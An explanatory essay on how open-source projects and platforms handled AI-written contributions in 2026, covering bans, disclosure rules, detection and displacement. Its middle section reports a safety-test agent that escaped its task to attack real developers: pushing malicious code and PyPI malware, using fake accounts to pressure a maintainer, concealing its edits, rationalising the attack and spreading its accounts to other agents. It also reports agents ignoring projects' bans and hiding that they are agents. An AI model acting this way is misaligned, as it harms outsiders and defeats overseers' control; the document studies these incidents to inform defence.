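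On this view, a first pull request matters mostly for what it shows about its author, and AI-written code shows very little. Cro's experience of such code was mostly bad. Some of it didn't compile, and some newcomers submitted 10,000 lines in their first pull request. Others denied using a language model and then pasted its mistaken answers into the discussion. Cro accepts that a good contributor could use AI, but thinks it irrational to bet on someone who does while so many others are waiting.

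Critics object that nobody can tell whether a language model wrote a piece of code. Cro replies that they have missed the point, and this is partly convincing. Reviewers' questions will usually expose someone who relies on a chatbot, and the ban lets reviewers end the conversation there, but by then they have already spent some of the time the ban was supposed to save. Someone who uses AI skilfully and keeps quiet about it may never be caught, but by Cro's reasoning that person might be worth the reviewers' time anyway.

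The argument depends on a large supply of capable people who don't use AI. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that adoption of coding agents in early 2026 was close to 30 percent across GitHub and 76 percent in new projects. If adoption keeps rising, the ban will shut out more of the newcomers Zig wants. Cro says the foundation will adjust its policy as it learns.

The ban may also keep some useful code out of Zig. The developers of Bun, a JavaScript tool written in Zig, changed their own version of the Zig compiler so that it builds Bun four times as fast. They said they had no plans to offer the change to Zig because of its ban on AI-written contributions. However, a Zig developer cited by Willison (2026) said the project would have turned down this patch anyway, because it has implications for the design of the language.

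### Linux: a person answers for the code

The Linux kernel's developers allow AI assistance if a human takes responsibility for the result. Since 2004 the kernel has used the Developer Certificate of Origin, the same declaration that QEMU requires. A program can't make a legal declaration, so a person has to sign for AI-assisted code and answer for it in review. Contributors are also supposed to credit the AI tools they used. The developers recently dropped the requirement to name the model, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

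QEMU's developers banned AI-written code because of the same certificate. The kernel's developers instead let contributors judge whether they can honestly sign it, and hold them responsible for the consequences. Under the kernel's rule, useful patches keep coming in and reviewers have someone to question. Careful programmers can still use AI, but an agent can't contribute if its operator won't sign.

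Requiring a person to sign for code offers less protection against volume, because a responsible person can sign for far more code than anyone has time to read. Collina took responsibility for all 19,000 lines he submitted to Node.js, and the petitioners were still unhappy. A signature also doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie, as the University of Minnesota's researchers showed when they sent patches to the Linux kernel under invented names.

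### Ladybird and other projects that closed to outside code

On 5 June 2026 the developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, stopped taking code from outsiders. More than 1,200 people had contributed to the browser by then. Kling (2026) announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that the project would close every open pull request and accept no patches by email, comment or any other route. Outsiders may still report bugs, test websites and join design discussions.

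Ladybird's developers don't object to AI. Kling, the project's founder, had used coding agents to produce about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, which would have taken months by hand, according to Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests*. The project stopped accepting public pull requests because "a substantial patch used to imply substantial effort", and maintainers had treated that effort as a sign of good faith. A browser runs code from any website a user visits, so a single well-disguised flaw could be disastrous. Kling also mentions patient campaigns to win maintainers' trust and abuse it. Shigeoka takes this as a reference to the 2024 attack on xz utils, in which someone planted a back door in the compression tool. If so, an incident did influence the decision, but it was caused by a trusted contributor, not an AI agent.

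Closing the project to outside contributions protects users from strangers' code and saves maintainers the time they spent reviewing it, whether or not the strangers used AI. It also excludes careful human contributors. Critics asked whether such a project was still open source. Defenders pointed to SQLite, a very widely used database that has long kept tight control over outside code. Ladybird's licence still lets anyone copy and change the browser.

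Other closures were less complete. Codex still takes pull requests by invitation, and some outsiders now file feature requests that link to finished code in their own copies of the project. Ladybird's maintainers refuse to treat such copies as a queue for review, presumably because they would end up with the same work. At tldraw, the maintainers had started part of the flood themselves. Ruiz had used an AI command to turn minor oddities into issues, and outsiders had fed those issues to their own agents, which sent back code that nobody had thought through.

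Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained 84 Python projects, gave its members the right to change the code directly. In March it announced that it would shut down, saying that this arrangement was untenable amid AI-generated spam. It could not have adopted Ladybird's solution without giving up its practice of trusting newcomers from the start.

Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's maintainers started out by sending patches to projects they cared about. The announcement doesn't explain how the project will find its next maintainers.

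## July to December 2026: an attack during a safety test, and bans by a code host and a forum

Ladybird's developers closed their project in June partly because they feared that a stranger would slip a disguised flaw into the browser. Seven weeks later, an AI agent tried to do this to another open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

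### An agent leaves its test

The test was a security challenge in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the actions during a long effort, so the total is a poor guide to how often agents behave like this.

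That agent had failed to solve the challenge inside the network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent noticed one of the machines contacting GitHub and looked for a project from which the machine might download software. The project it chose belonged to developers unconnected to the test. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press for approval of its pull request. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for AI coding assistants.

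It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". Rathbun and TomWikiAssist had also complained about their treatment, but both had said they were agents.

The agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. This is better evidence of misconduct spreading between agents than anything in the Rathbun and TomWikiAssist cases, though the later agents had the same task and were following the first agent's instructions.

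AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. By default, GitHub does not run automatic checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them. According to the security group Red Sky Alliance, this gave the reviewer the chance to catch the attack. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

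Another test went worse. Red Sky Alliance reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found one in which Mythos 5 had published malware on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Within an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. No maintainer had to approve the package, because anyone can publish a new one on PyPI.

### How far the test conditions explain the attack

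AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, in order to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve by the intended route.

The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even with the correct instructions. Anthropic seems to have come to view the episode more seriously. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was mainly about how to test agents safely. Constantin reports that by late October Anthropic was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

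Most operators could not have set up this test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model by invitation only, and AISI said nobody can buy the configuration it used. But someone who runs an OpenClaw agent may also give it internet access and a difficult goal, and then not watch it. AISI's agents had been acting against outsiders for about three days before its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour. Its general monitoring was designed to protect its own systems, and nobody was following the agents' work in real time.

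### The October replays

AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results and describes replays of the attack with no connection to the real internet.

During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue from there. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every replay. When the researchers paused a replay and asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack,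 it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

This is discouraging for projects that address their rules to agents. llama.cpp, for example, tells unattended agents to stop, but an agent may read that instruction and go ahead anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an operator's direct orders might carry more weight than a note in a summary. A stranger's contribution policy probably carries less weight than such a note.

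Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and some of its reasons were plainly bad. The project had a file called CLAUDE.md, which developers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a character planted for the test. But many human developers have such a file, and some projects put their AI rules in one. A model could therefore use the file that sets a maintainer's limits for agents as an excuse to ignore those limits.

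Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as "motivated reasoning". All the clearly invalid justifications supported the conclusion that let the model continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models did. This evidence is fairly persuasive, although the researchers knew little about Mythos 5's training and could only suggest that the training had favoured completing tasks.

They also built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models. In each scenario the model had an authorised target and could be tempted to attack someone else. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's:

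| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
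| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or only better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs the model stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

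The last column matters most to a platform. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because of obstacles such as the difficulty of carrying one out. Models like this might attack more often where it is easier. Obstacles such as sign-up checks and limits on new accounts therefore have some value against an agent that would ignore a written rule, although the agent in July got past GitHub's sign-up checks.

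### No known rule change

No project or platform is known to have changed its contribution rules because of the July attack. A small project might have done so without announcing it, but GitHub, where the attack took place, had little reason to, because its acceptable use policies already prohibited impersonation, misrepresenting one's identity and coordinated inauthentic activity. AISI told GitHub what had happened, and together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with.

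AISI changed its procedures after the attack. It now has to justify giving a test internet access, which used to be standard, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. By the time of iTnews' report, it had also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar conduct. The University of Zurich also changed its procedures after its secret experiment on Reddit. In both cases the platform's rules already forbade the conduct, and the institution running the experiment could do more than the volunteers to prevent it from happening again. Unlike the university, AISI did not intend to involve anyone outside its test. It disclosed the attack a week after discovering it.

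The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event about as well as the matplotlib dispute does, but the reaction was muted, perhaps because the attack failed. Järviniemi and colleagues also redacted the maintainer's name, whereas Shambaugh told his own story and helped other projects find rules they could copy.

### Codeberg votes against mostly AI-written projects

The broadest bans of these months had much more ordinary causes. Codeberg is a code host run by a German non-profit association and funded by donations. The association's members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to exclude software written mostly by AI. About half the active members took part.

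Voting lasted 14 days and closed on 22 July, three days before AISI's agents first went out of bounds, so the attack cannot have influenced the result. OpenAI disclosed its own security incident on 21 July, but by then members had been voting for almost two weeks.

The new clause in Codeberg's terms of use forbids sharing projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* quotes the clause's two reasons: the unclear copyright status of such code and the lack of safeguards against harmful code. Doubts about copyright also led to the bans at Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU.

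Codeberg's announcement of 23 July, *Protecting Our FLOSS Commons from LLMs*, puts much more emphasis on money (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software). A type of drive that Codeberg used to buy for €700 now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. AI companies' crawlers overload its servers by requesting every possible page. Some projects with one developer and practically no users use at least as much storage and automated testing as the largest community projects. Codeberg doesn't want to spend donations on "large ghost projects".

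Codeberg also raises the issue of trust, saying that contributors who put in real effort now face accusations of using AI, while others tell their models to hide signs of AI use. It believes that people who can generate a program for their own use have less reason to improve a shared one.

Codeberg planned to enforce the rule gently, with no mass deletion and no significant effort to scan projects automatically. Its informal guidelines divide projects roughly as follows:

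- Projects with an active community or a substantial history from before language models are unlikely to be affected, even if they have accepted some AI-written contributions.
- Small experiments and personal scripts that use few resources are discouraged but will probably be tolerated.
- Projects that agents create autonomously, that rely heavily on AI or that use far more resources than their human developers could explain may no longer be welcome. The same goes for users who send AI-written contributions to projects that forbid them.

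Under the last item, the host gives some backing to a project's own AI policy, so someone who ignores that policy may face consequences beyond the rejection of one pull request.

The guidelines are more sensible than the clause, but they don't match it well. For example, a small experiment written entirely by AI breaks the terms but will probably stay online. In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) accepts Codeberg's right to make this choice but wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the software on it. Ronacher thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can do worse at this than a corporation. This is a good criticism, because a developer deciding where to put several years of work needs to know whether "mostly" refers to lines of code, effort or something else, and whether the next vote will redefine it.

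Codeberg's members were voting on what kind of place Codeberg should be as well as on its bills. They also approved a promise never to train AI models on users' code and a statement that these technologies are incompatible with responsible free software. If cost were the only problem, Codeberg could limit storage and testing for everyone, as GitHub limits open pull requests, without judging who wrote the code.

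Sneddon (2026), in *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*, compares the vote with a policy that Flathub, an app store for Linux, had recently adopted because automated submissions were overwhelming its volunteer reviewers. Codeberg was instead short of disk space, and neither platform was reacting to an attack.

### SourceHut goes further

A second code host, SourceHut (2026), followed within weeks. It announced on 27 August that, from 10 September, new projects could not contain original content "written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or other generative AI. The ban covers code, bug reports and emails. It also excludes software with AI features, whether or not AI was used to write it. Existing projects may stay if they adopt consistent rules for their future work.

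SourceHut's announcement opens by citing Codeberg's decision, though SourceHut had been considering restrictions for some time. Codeberg clearly influenced SourceHut, but SourceHut did not copy Codeberg's text or its qualifier "mostly". SourceHut's staff decided after a discussion in which, by their account, users broadly supported restrictions.

SourceHut also complains of wasted computing time and crawlers, but it describes its reasons as "more about politics and ethics than anything else". It objects to the energy that AI consumes, its effects on workers and its use by governments. It cites one troubling incident from open source, in which someone used a language model to rewrite the chardet library and get around its licence. Its long list of harms doesn't include the attack on a maintainer, which had been public for more than three weeks by then. If the staff had been thinking of AISI's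 disclosure, they would most likely have mentioned it there.

SourceHut concedes that language models find real bugs and have made open-source software more robust. Developers may use AI privately to review code or look for security flaws, as long as they write the code themselves. They may also host a copy of the Linux kernel on SourceHut, but SourceHut would not accept the kernel's main project, because its developers allow AI assistance.

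SourceHut relies on users to be honest about their AI use. It will not use detection tools or look for hidden use, but it will suspend people it catches lying. It already trusts users to decide how much they can afford to pay, so this approach has some basis, at least for people who want to belong there.

### r/opensource closes its doors to AI projects

On 24 October the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, banned posts about projects that use AI, were produced by an AI tool or are for use with AI. They also added several conditions unrelated to AI (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*). A project must be at least a year old, actively maintained and under a recognised open-source licence, with an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account at least a year old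 and a substantial record on the site. Registered non-profits can get approval to skip the minimums.

The moderators were tired of requests for exceptions. They estimated that 20 people a day asked for one after trying to post, and the new rules permanently ban anyone who asks. If each message took five minutes, the requests would take up about 100 minutes of volunteer time a day. That workload explains the penalty for asking better than it explains the ban on every project that uses AI, though both rules let moderators turn projects away without examining them.

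A user called bikes-n-math had maintained a package for nine years without AI and had earned more than 300 stars on GitHub. The package no longer qualified because bikes-n-math was its only contributor. More than a dozen people asked whether the rules now excluded the Linux kernel, since its founder, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it.

Non-English speakers were told to "find a different community" because the moderators could not distinguish AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. The English Wikipedia and matplotlib face the same difficulty but allow AI help with translation under certain conditions. One moderator, ssddanbrown, objected to both the rule and its tone, and had learned of the changes only from the site's notifications.

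Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the rules, was asked how to tell an AI-written project from one whose developers only use AI to check for bugs, and answered, "There's no 'objective' way to implement this policy." The forum's members, like Codeberg's users, therefore have trouble predicting what will be removed, and they also risk a permanent ban if they ask.

Protests and a rival forum followed within two days of the ban, according to the Polish computer magazine PC Format (*Moderatorzy Reddita zakazują projektów open source z AI*, 2026). The moderators promised to revisit the rules, but by 27 October they had not decided which exceptions to make, according to Popular AI (*Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*, 2026).

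### What the bans could have done against the attack

Rising hardware costs and a full inbox led to some of the year's strictest platform rules, while the most dangerous conduct led to no known rule. Three bans are a small sample, but they are consistent with the reasons that individual projects gave. Volunteers seem to act on burdens they feel every day, and a severe attack that one maintainer stopped did not affect anyone else's daily work.

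Codeberg's ban could not have prevented an attack like the one in July, because the ban mainly concerns what a project contains. The attacker wanted to add a small piece of malicious code to someone else's project, which would still have consisted mostly of human work. Codeberg could have removed the fake accounts afterwards, but GitHub did the equivalent without banning AI.

The malicious code would have broken SourceHut's new terms simply because a model wrote it. But SourceHut relies on users to be honest and does not look for hidden AI use, and this agent was inventing people. Banning its account would also have done little, because the agent was prepared to start again under another name.

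The forum doesn't host code, so its ban on AI projects doesn't affect which contributions a maintainer accepts. The parts of its policy that drew complaints from people who don't use AI would work best against fake accounts, because an agent can't create a year-old account with a long record in an afternoon. A code project can get similar protection by accepting pull requests only from existing collaborators, or only from people vouched for by someone it trusts. Either rule would have blocked the July pull request, but it would also have blocked those from honest newcomers. These rules would not necessarily stop a patient attacker like the one behind the xz utils back door.

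Bans may still improve security indirectly, even if attackers ignore them, by reducing the number of pull requests that maintainers have to review. The July attack failed because a maintainer read the code carefully, and a maintainer with fifty bad pull requests waiting is more likely to miss the malicious one. Nobody has measured this effect. It would be stronger for rules on contributions than for Codeberg's rule on hosting, which saves disk space but very little of a reviewer's time.

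## Disclosure, concealment and displacement after the bans

Opponents of bans often predict that operators will hide their agents instead of withdrawing them. How likely that is depends on what an operator stands to gain. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

### When hiding pays

Suppose that an accepted contribution is worth 1 to the operator, a rejected one is worth nothing, and getting caught with a hidden agent costs 1, because the project blocks the account. If maintainers don't detect the agent, they accept its work 40 percent of the time. With d as the chance of detection, a hidden contribution is worth on average:

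0.4 × (1 − d) − d = 0.4 − 1.4d

Under a ban, maintainers accept nothing from a declared agent, so hiding is better as long as its value, 0.4 − 1.4d, is above zero. That is true while d is below 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29 percent. Under a disclosure rule, if maintainers accept 30 percent of declared agents' contributions, hiding is better only while 0.4 − 1.4d is above 0.3. This requires d to be below 0.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 7 percent.

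An operator who expects a 15 percent chance of detection would therefore declare the agent under a disclosure rule but hide it under a ban. At 3 percent the operator hides it under either rule, and at 40 percent the ban works and the operator gives up. A ban creates new concealment only between 7 and 29 percent, and these limits depend heavily on the penalty:

| Cost of getting caught | Hiding pays under a ban if detection is below | Hiding beats declaring if detection is below |
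|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a throwaway account) | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 7% |
| 5 (an account with years of good standing) | 7% | 2% |

If operators can replace a blocked account in minutes, maintainers would have to catch four out of five hidden agents for a ban to deter anyone.

A ban also changes which operators remain. For example, a site might have 60 operators who run agents openly and 40 who do so in secret. If the site bans agents, 45 of the open operators might obey while the other 15 start hiding. The total would fall from 100 to 55, which is an improvement, but the number of hidden operators would rise from 40 to 55. Moderators who count only open operators would see a drop from 60 to zero. The ban would have removed the operators who were easiest to find and probably the most willing to answer questions and fix mistakes.

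The calculation assumes that operators know the rule and weigh up their options. In 2026 many of them apparently did neither.

### Hidden agents and misunderstood rules

Wikipedia had one apparent case of concealment. On 19 March 2026, editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind to the administrators. According to The Wikipedian, it was making machine-written edits to a range of articles, disguising where it connected from and ignoring warnings. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it never announced that it was an agent. It stopped editing without protest, and an administrator blocked it.

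The broader ban on AI-written article text came a day later, so it cannot be why HermeneuticMind's operator concealed the agent. But Wikipedia already required approval for bots and discouraged articles written by language models, so the operator had a reason to conceal it. The operator may have seen what happened to TomWikiAssist earlier that month and decided not to declare the agent, though nobody has found evidence of this. People know about HermeneuticMind only because editors caught it. One editor was willing to bet that anyone in the Village Pump discussion could run an agent on Wikipedia without being detected.

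Libera.Chat is a volunteer-run chat network that many open-source projects use. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept connecting agents built on OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes, although the network forbids them. Several operators had emailed the staff, apparently believing that the policy didn't cover their software, which suggests they weren't trying to hide their agents.

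Their mistake is understandable, because no single rule at Libera.Chat forbids agents. Bots may not join a channel without its operators' permission. Staff assume that a language model may at some point do anything its software allows, and they may ban software that is prone to breaking the rules. An agent that can join channels by itself is therefore forbidden even if it has never done so. Someone whose agent has behaved well could easily miss this, or prefer to overlook it. TomWikiAssist gave a rather similar explanation of how it had read Wikipedia's bot policy.

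The staff agreed to clarify the network's FAQ. They decided not to name particular programs in the policy because they thought operators whose software was not listed would consider themselves exempt. Projects such as attrs and requests, which name OpenClaw in their rules, run that risk.

Many agents never see the rules. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents real bug reports from 49 projects that had rules on AI. Each agent fixed the bug in a sealed copy of the project and wrote a pull request description. The researchers then checked whether the agent had followed one particular rule, such as declaring AI use or refusing to contribute where the project bans AI.

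Without prompting, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs, not counting files their software loads automatically. They broke the rule in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file. Depending on the model, they made a truthful declaration in 17 to 40 percent of the runs that required one. No agent declined to contribute to projects that ban AI.

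Showing the agents the rule increased disclosure but had little effect on compliance with bans. When a file that the agents load automatically contained the disclosure rule, two of the four models complied about three quarters of the time. When the file contained a ban, three models still never refused, and the fourth refused in 3 of 30 runs. Even when told directly that the contribution broke the ban and should be withdrawn, the most compliant model withdrew it in 7 of 30 runs.

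In the experiment, a written ban had almost no effect unless it reached the agent's operator. An operator who never sees the ban may go on breaking it without hiding anything. The agents were working on a task from their operator, and it isn't obvious that an agent should drop that task because of a stranger's file. Newer models have since replaced the four in the experiment and may behave better.

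### How much AI use goes undeclared in code

About half of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues collected require contributors to disclose AI use, but the pull requests that maintainers flag as slop seldom include a disclosure. Raskin and colleagues read 1,779 of these pull requests. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9 percent, admitted it after a maintainer asked in 1.6 percent, and did not disclose it in the other 84.5 percent.

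The sample does not show how often contributors concealed their use of AI. Not every project in it asked for a declaration, and some of the flagged work may have come from inexperienced people who used no AI. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the pull request looked AI-generated. The sample also leaves out people who hid their AI use well enough to avoid suspicion and people who declared it and sent good work.

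Projects that ask every contributor about AI use give a better measure of disclosure. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) searched the pull requests of eight well-known scientific Python projects that include this question in their contributor forms. In the median project, contributors declared AI use in 4.56 percent of pull requests from January to September 2026. In a separate survey of people who work with quantum software, 715 of 917 respondents (78 percent) said they used AI tools for that work.

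The two figures describe different people, and someone who uses AI to read papers may still write code by hand. But the gap is so large that many contributors must be leaving the question unanswered. The declarations also come from few people. In one project, a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that mentioned AI.

Whether a contribution carries a label depends partly on the software. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 commits whose messages mentioned an AI tool. Of those that mentioned Claude, 80.5 percent explicitly credited it, compared with 9.0 percent for Copilot. Differences in users' honesty are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hora and colleagues point out that some coding agents add a credit line by default, and Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that one popular editor changed its default for crediting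 Copilot in three consecutive releases. A missing label may therefore mean only that the contributor kept the default settings.

Software can't reliably identify agents' commits once the label is missing. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits, removed the agents' signatures and tested whether detectors could still identify their work. Agents had made about 6 percent of the commits in the test. When the best detector flagged a commit, it was right at most 33 percent of the time, so a maintainer who trusted it would wrongly accuse about two people for every agent caught. The detector's true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the researchers had to count every unlabelled commit as human, and some must have come from undeclared agents.

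*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of detection, but it analysed 33,580 pull requests from five known agents, and a detector trained on familiar agents may not recognise a new one. One of the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested did little better than chance on commits by Claude Code when they left that agent out of its training.

They also describe a dispute that shows how hard it can be for maintainers to establish whether AI wrote a contribution. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and carried no agent's signature. The contributor replied that AI had supplied only autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but that is not evidence of who wrote the code.

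Nobody has measured how likely a hidden agent is to be detected. A project that wants to avoid false accusations has to let most doubtful cases go, so an agent that writes reasonable code probably has a low chance of being caught. That chance may well be below 7 percent, the level at which, in the calculation above, operators do better by hiding their agents even under a disclosure rule.

### What it costs to declare

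Contributors have less reason to hide their use of AI if admitting it does them no harm. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether each piece was labelled as written with AI and whether its author was labelled junior or senior. The junior label lowered reviewers' ratings of both the code and its author, but the AI label had no detectable effect on either rating.

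Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, and their employer sells an AI coding assistant. The researchers also could not tell how many of the engineers had noticed the label. In an earlier experiment that Butler and colleagues summarise, engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated authors who had used AI as 9 percent less competent. That penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the penalty for declaring AI assistance should shrink as more maintainers use AI.

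Disclosing AI use on GitHub had modest drawbacks even before 2026. Kraishan found that commits explicitly crediting an AI tool drew 23 percent more questions than those that mentioned one more vaguely, but the tone of the comments stayed neutral.

The operator of an unattended agent has to declare that AI did all the work, not just that it assisted. In an experiment from before language models, also summarised by Butler and colleagues, engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found a similar bias in AI systems that review research papers. None of the systems penalised papers for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalised papers for disclosing that AI had done all the work.

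Rathbun identified itself as an agent, and Shambaugh closed its pull request without reviewing the code. For an operator like Rathbun's, the 30 percent acceptance rate in the calculation may be much too high, even at a project with no formal ban. A disclosure rule encourages honesty only if maintainers sometimes accept disclosed contributions.

### Three years of disclosure rules at scientific journals

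In 2023, journals began requiring authors to declare AI use, so researchers have had longer to study the results than with the platforms' agent rules. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals, about 70 percent of which had a policy. Its estimates of the share of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers are based on changes in vocabulary and similar signs. The estimated share grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

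The researchers also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1 percent, disclosed using AI for writing. By early 2025 the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43 percent, but the estimated share of AI text was still about 40 times as high.

That ratio probably overstates the dishonesty. He and Bu could not distinguish text a model wrote from text it had only polished, and many authors may not think polishing needs a declaration. The rules are often unclear. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 computer science conferences, most of them based on the policies of four large societies. None of those four policies specified what details a declaration must contain.

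Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70 percent of journals had one, so this is roughly the share one would expect if the policies made no difference. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* attributes nondisclosure to stigma. He and Bu list stigma, ignorance of new rules and uncertainty about what needs to be disclosed as possible reasons, but they didn't measure any of these.

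Authors seem to disclose AI use more often when asked directly. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to declare it when they submit a manuscript. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in Nature that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed it. That is poor compliance, but still far above the one in a thousand that He and Bu found. Part of the difference may be that He and Bu counted only statements printed in the published paper.

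Only 27 of the journals in He and Bu's study banned AI outright, so it provides little evidence about bans. The cancer association banned manuscript reviewers from using AI in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over 29,544 comments by reviewers from 2021 to 2024. After the ban took effect, the number of comments flagged per quarter fell from 46 to 34. The abstract gives the drop as more than 50 percent, but these counts show a drop of 26 percent. The number then began to rise again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments.

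This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people keep using AI secretly after a ban, and some clearly did. But the ban may still have held many reviewers back. The detector flagged 4.8 percent of reviewers' comments in 2024, compared with 23 percent of abstracts by authors, who could use AI if they declared it. Reviewers may also have had less use for AI in the first place, and without similar journals that had no ban, there is no way to separate the two explanations.

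All this evidence concerns people using AI as a tool, and most of it comes from places that allow AI if its use is disclosed. Some contributors in those places still didn't disclose it, so people conceal AI use even without a ban. Nobody has followed a group of operators through a ban on agents to see how many stopped, moved elsewhere or hid their use. The Stack Exchange studies come closest, but they could not identify the people who hid their use.

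### Where banned communities went

The evidence on displacement is better, but it comes from human communities. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums because of harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to study what members of these two forums did next. More of them than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech, and hate speech did not increase significantly in the forums they moved to.

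This result is encouraging for bans, but the study covered only Reddit, so people who left may have continued elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examined two communities that did. After Reddit acted against r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who resent their lack of sexual partners, both set up their own websites. The new sites had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old forums, but the language of the r/The_Donald community showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move.

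Agents resemble these people only in part. An operator can also lose interest or get discouraged, and Rathbun's operator shut the agent down after the publicity. But a forum's members come for one another's company, so when Reddit closed a forum, many of them would have had to move at the same time to rebuild it, and a lot of them didn't bother. An agent sending code doesn't need a group to move with it. If one project blocks its account, the account still works at all the other projects on GitHub, and the agent can try the next one within minutes.

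Displacement is therefore likely to be greater for agents than it was for Reddit's users, at least when a single project adopts a ban. Some rules even encourage displacement. An agent that followed llama.cpp's instruction to cross the project off its list of targets would presumably choose another. A platform-wide ban is closer to what Reddit did, because the operator then has to open accounts elsewhere and learn how things work there.

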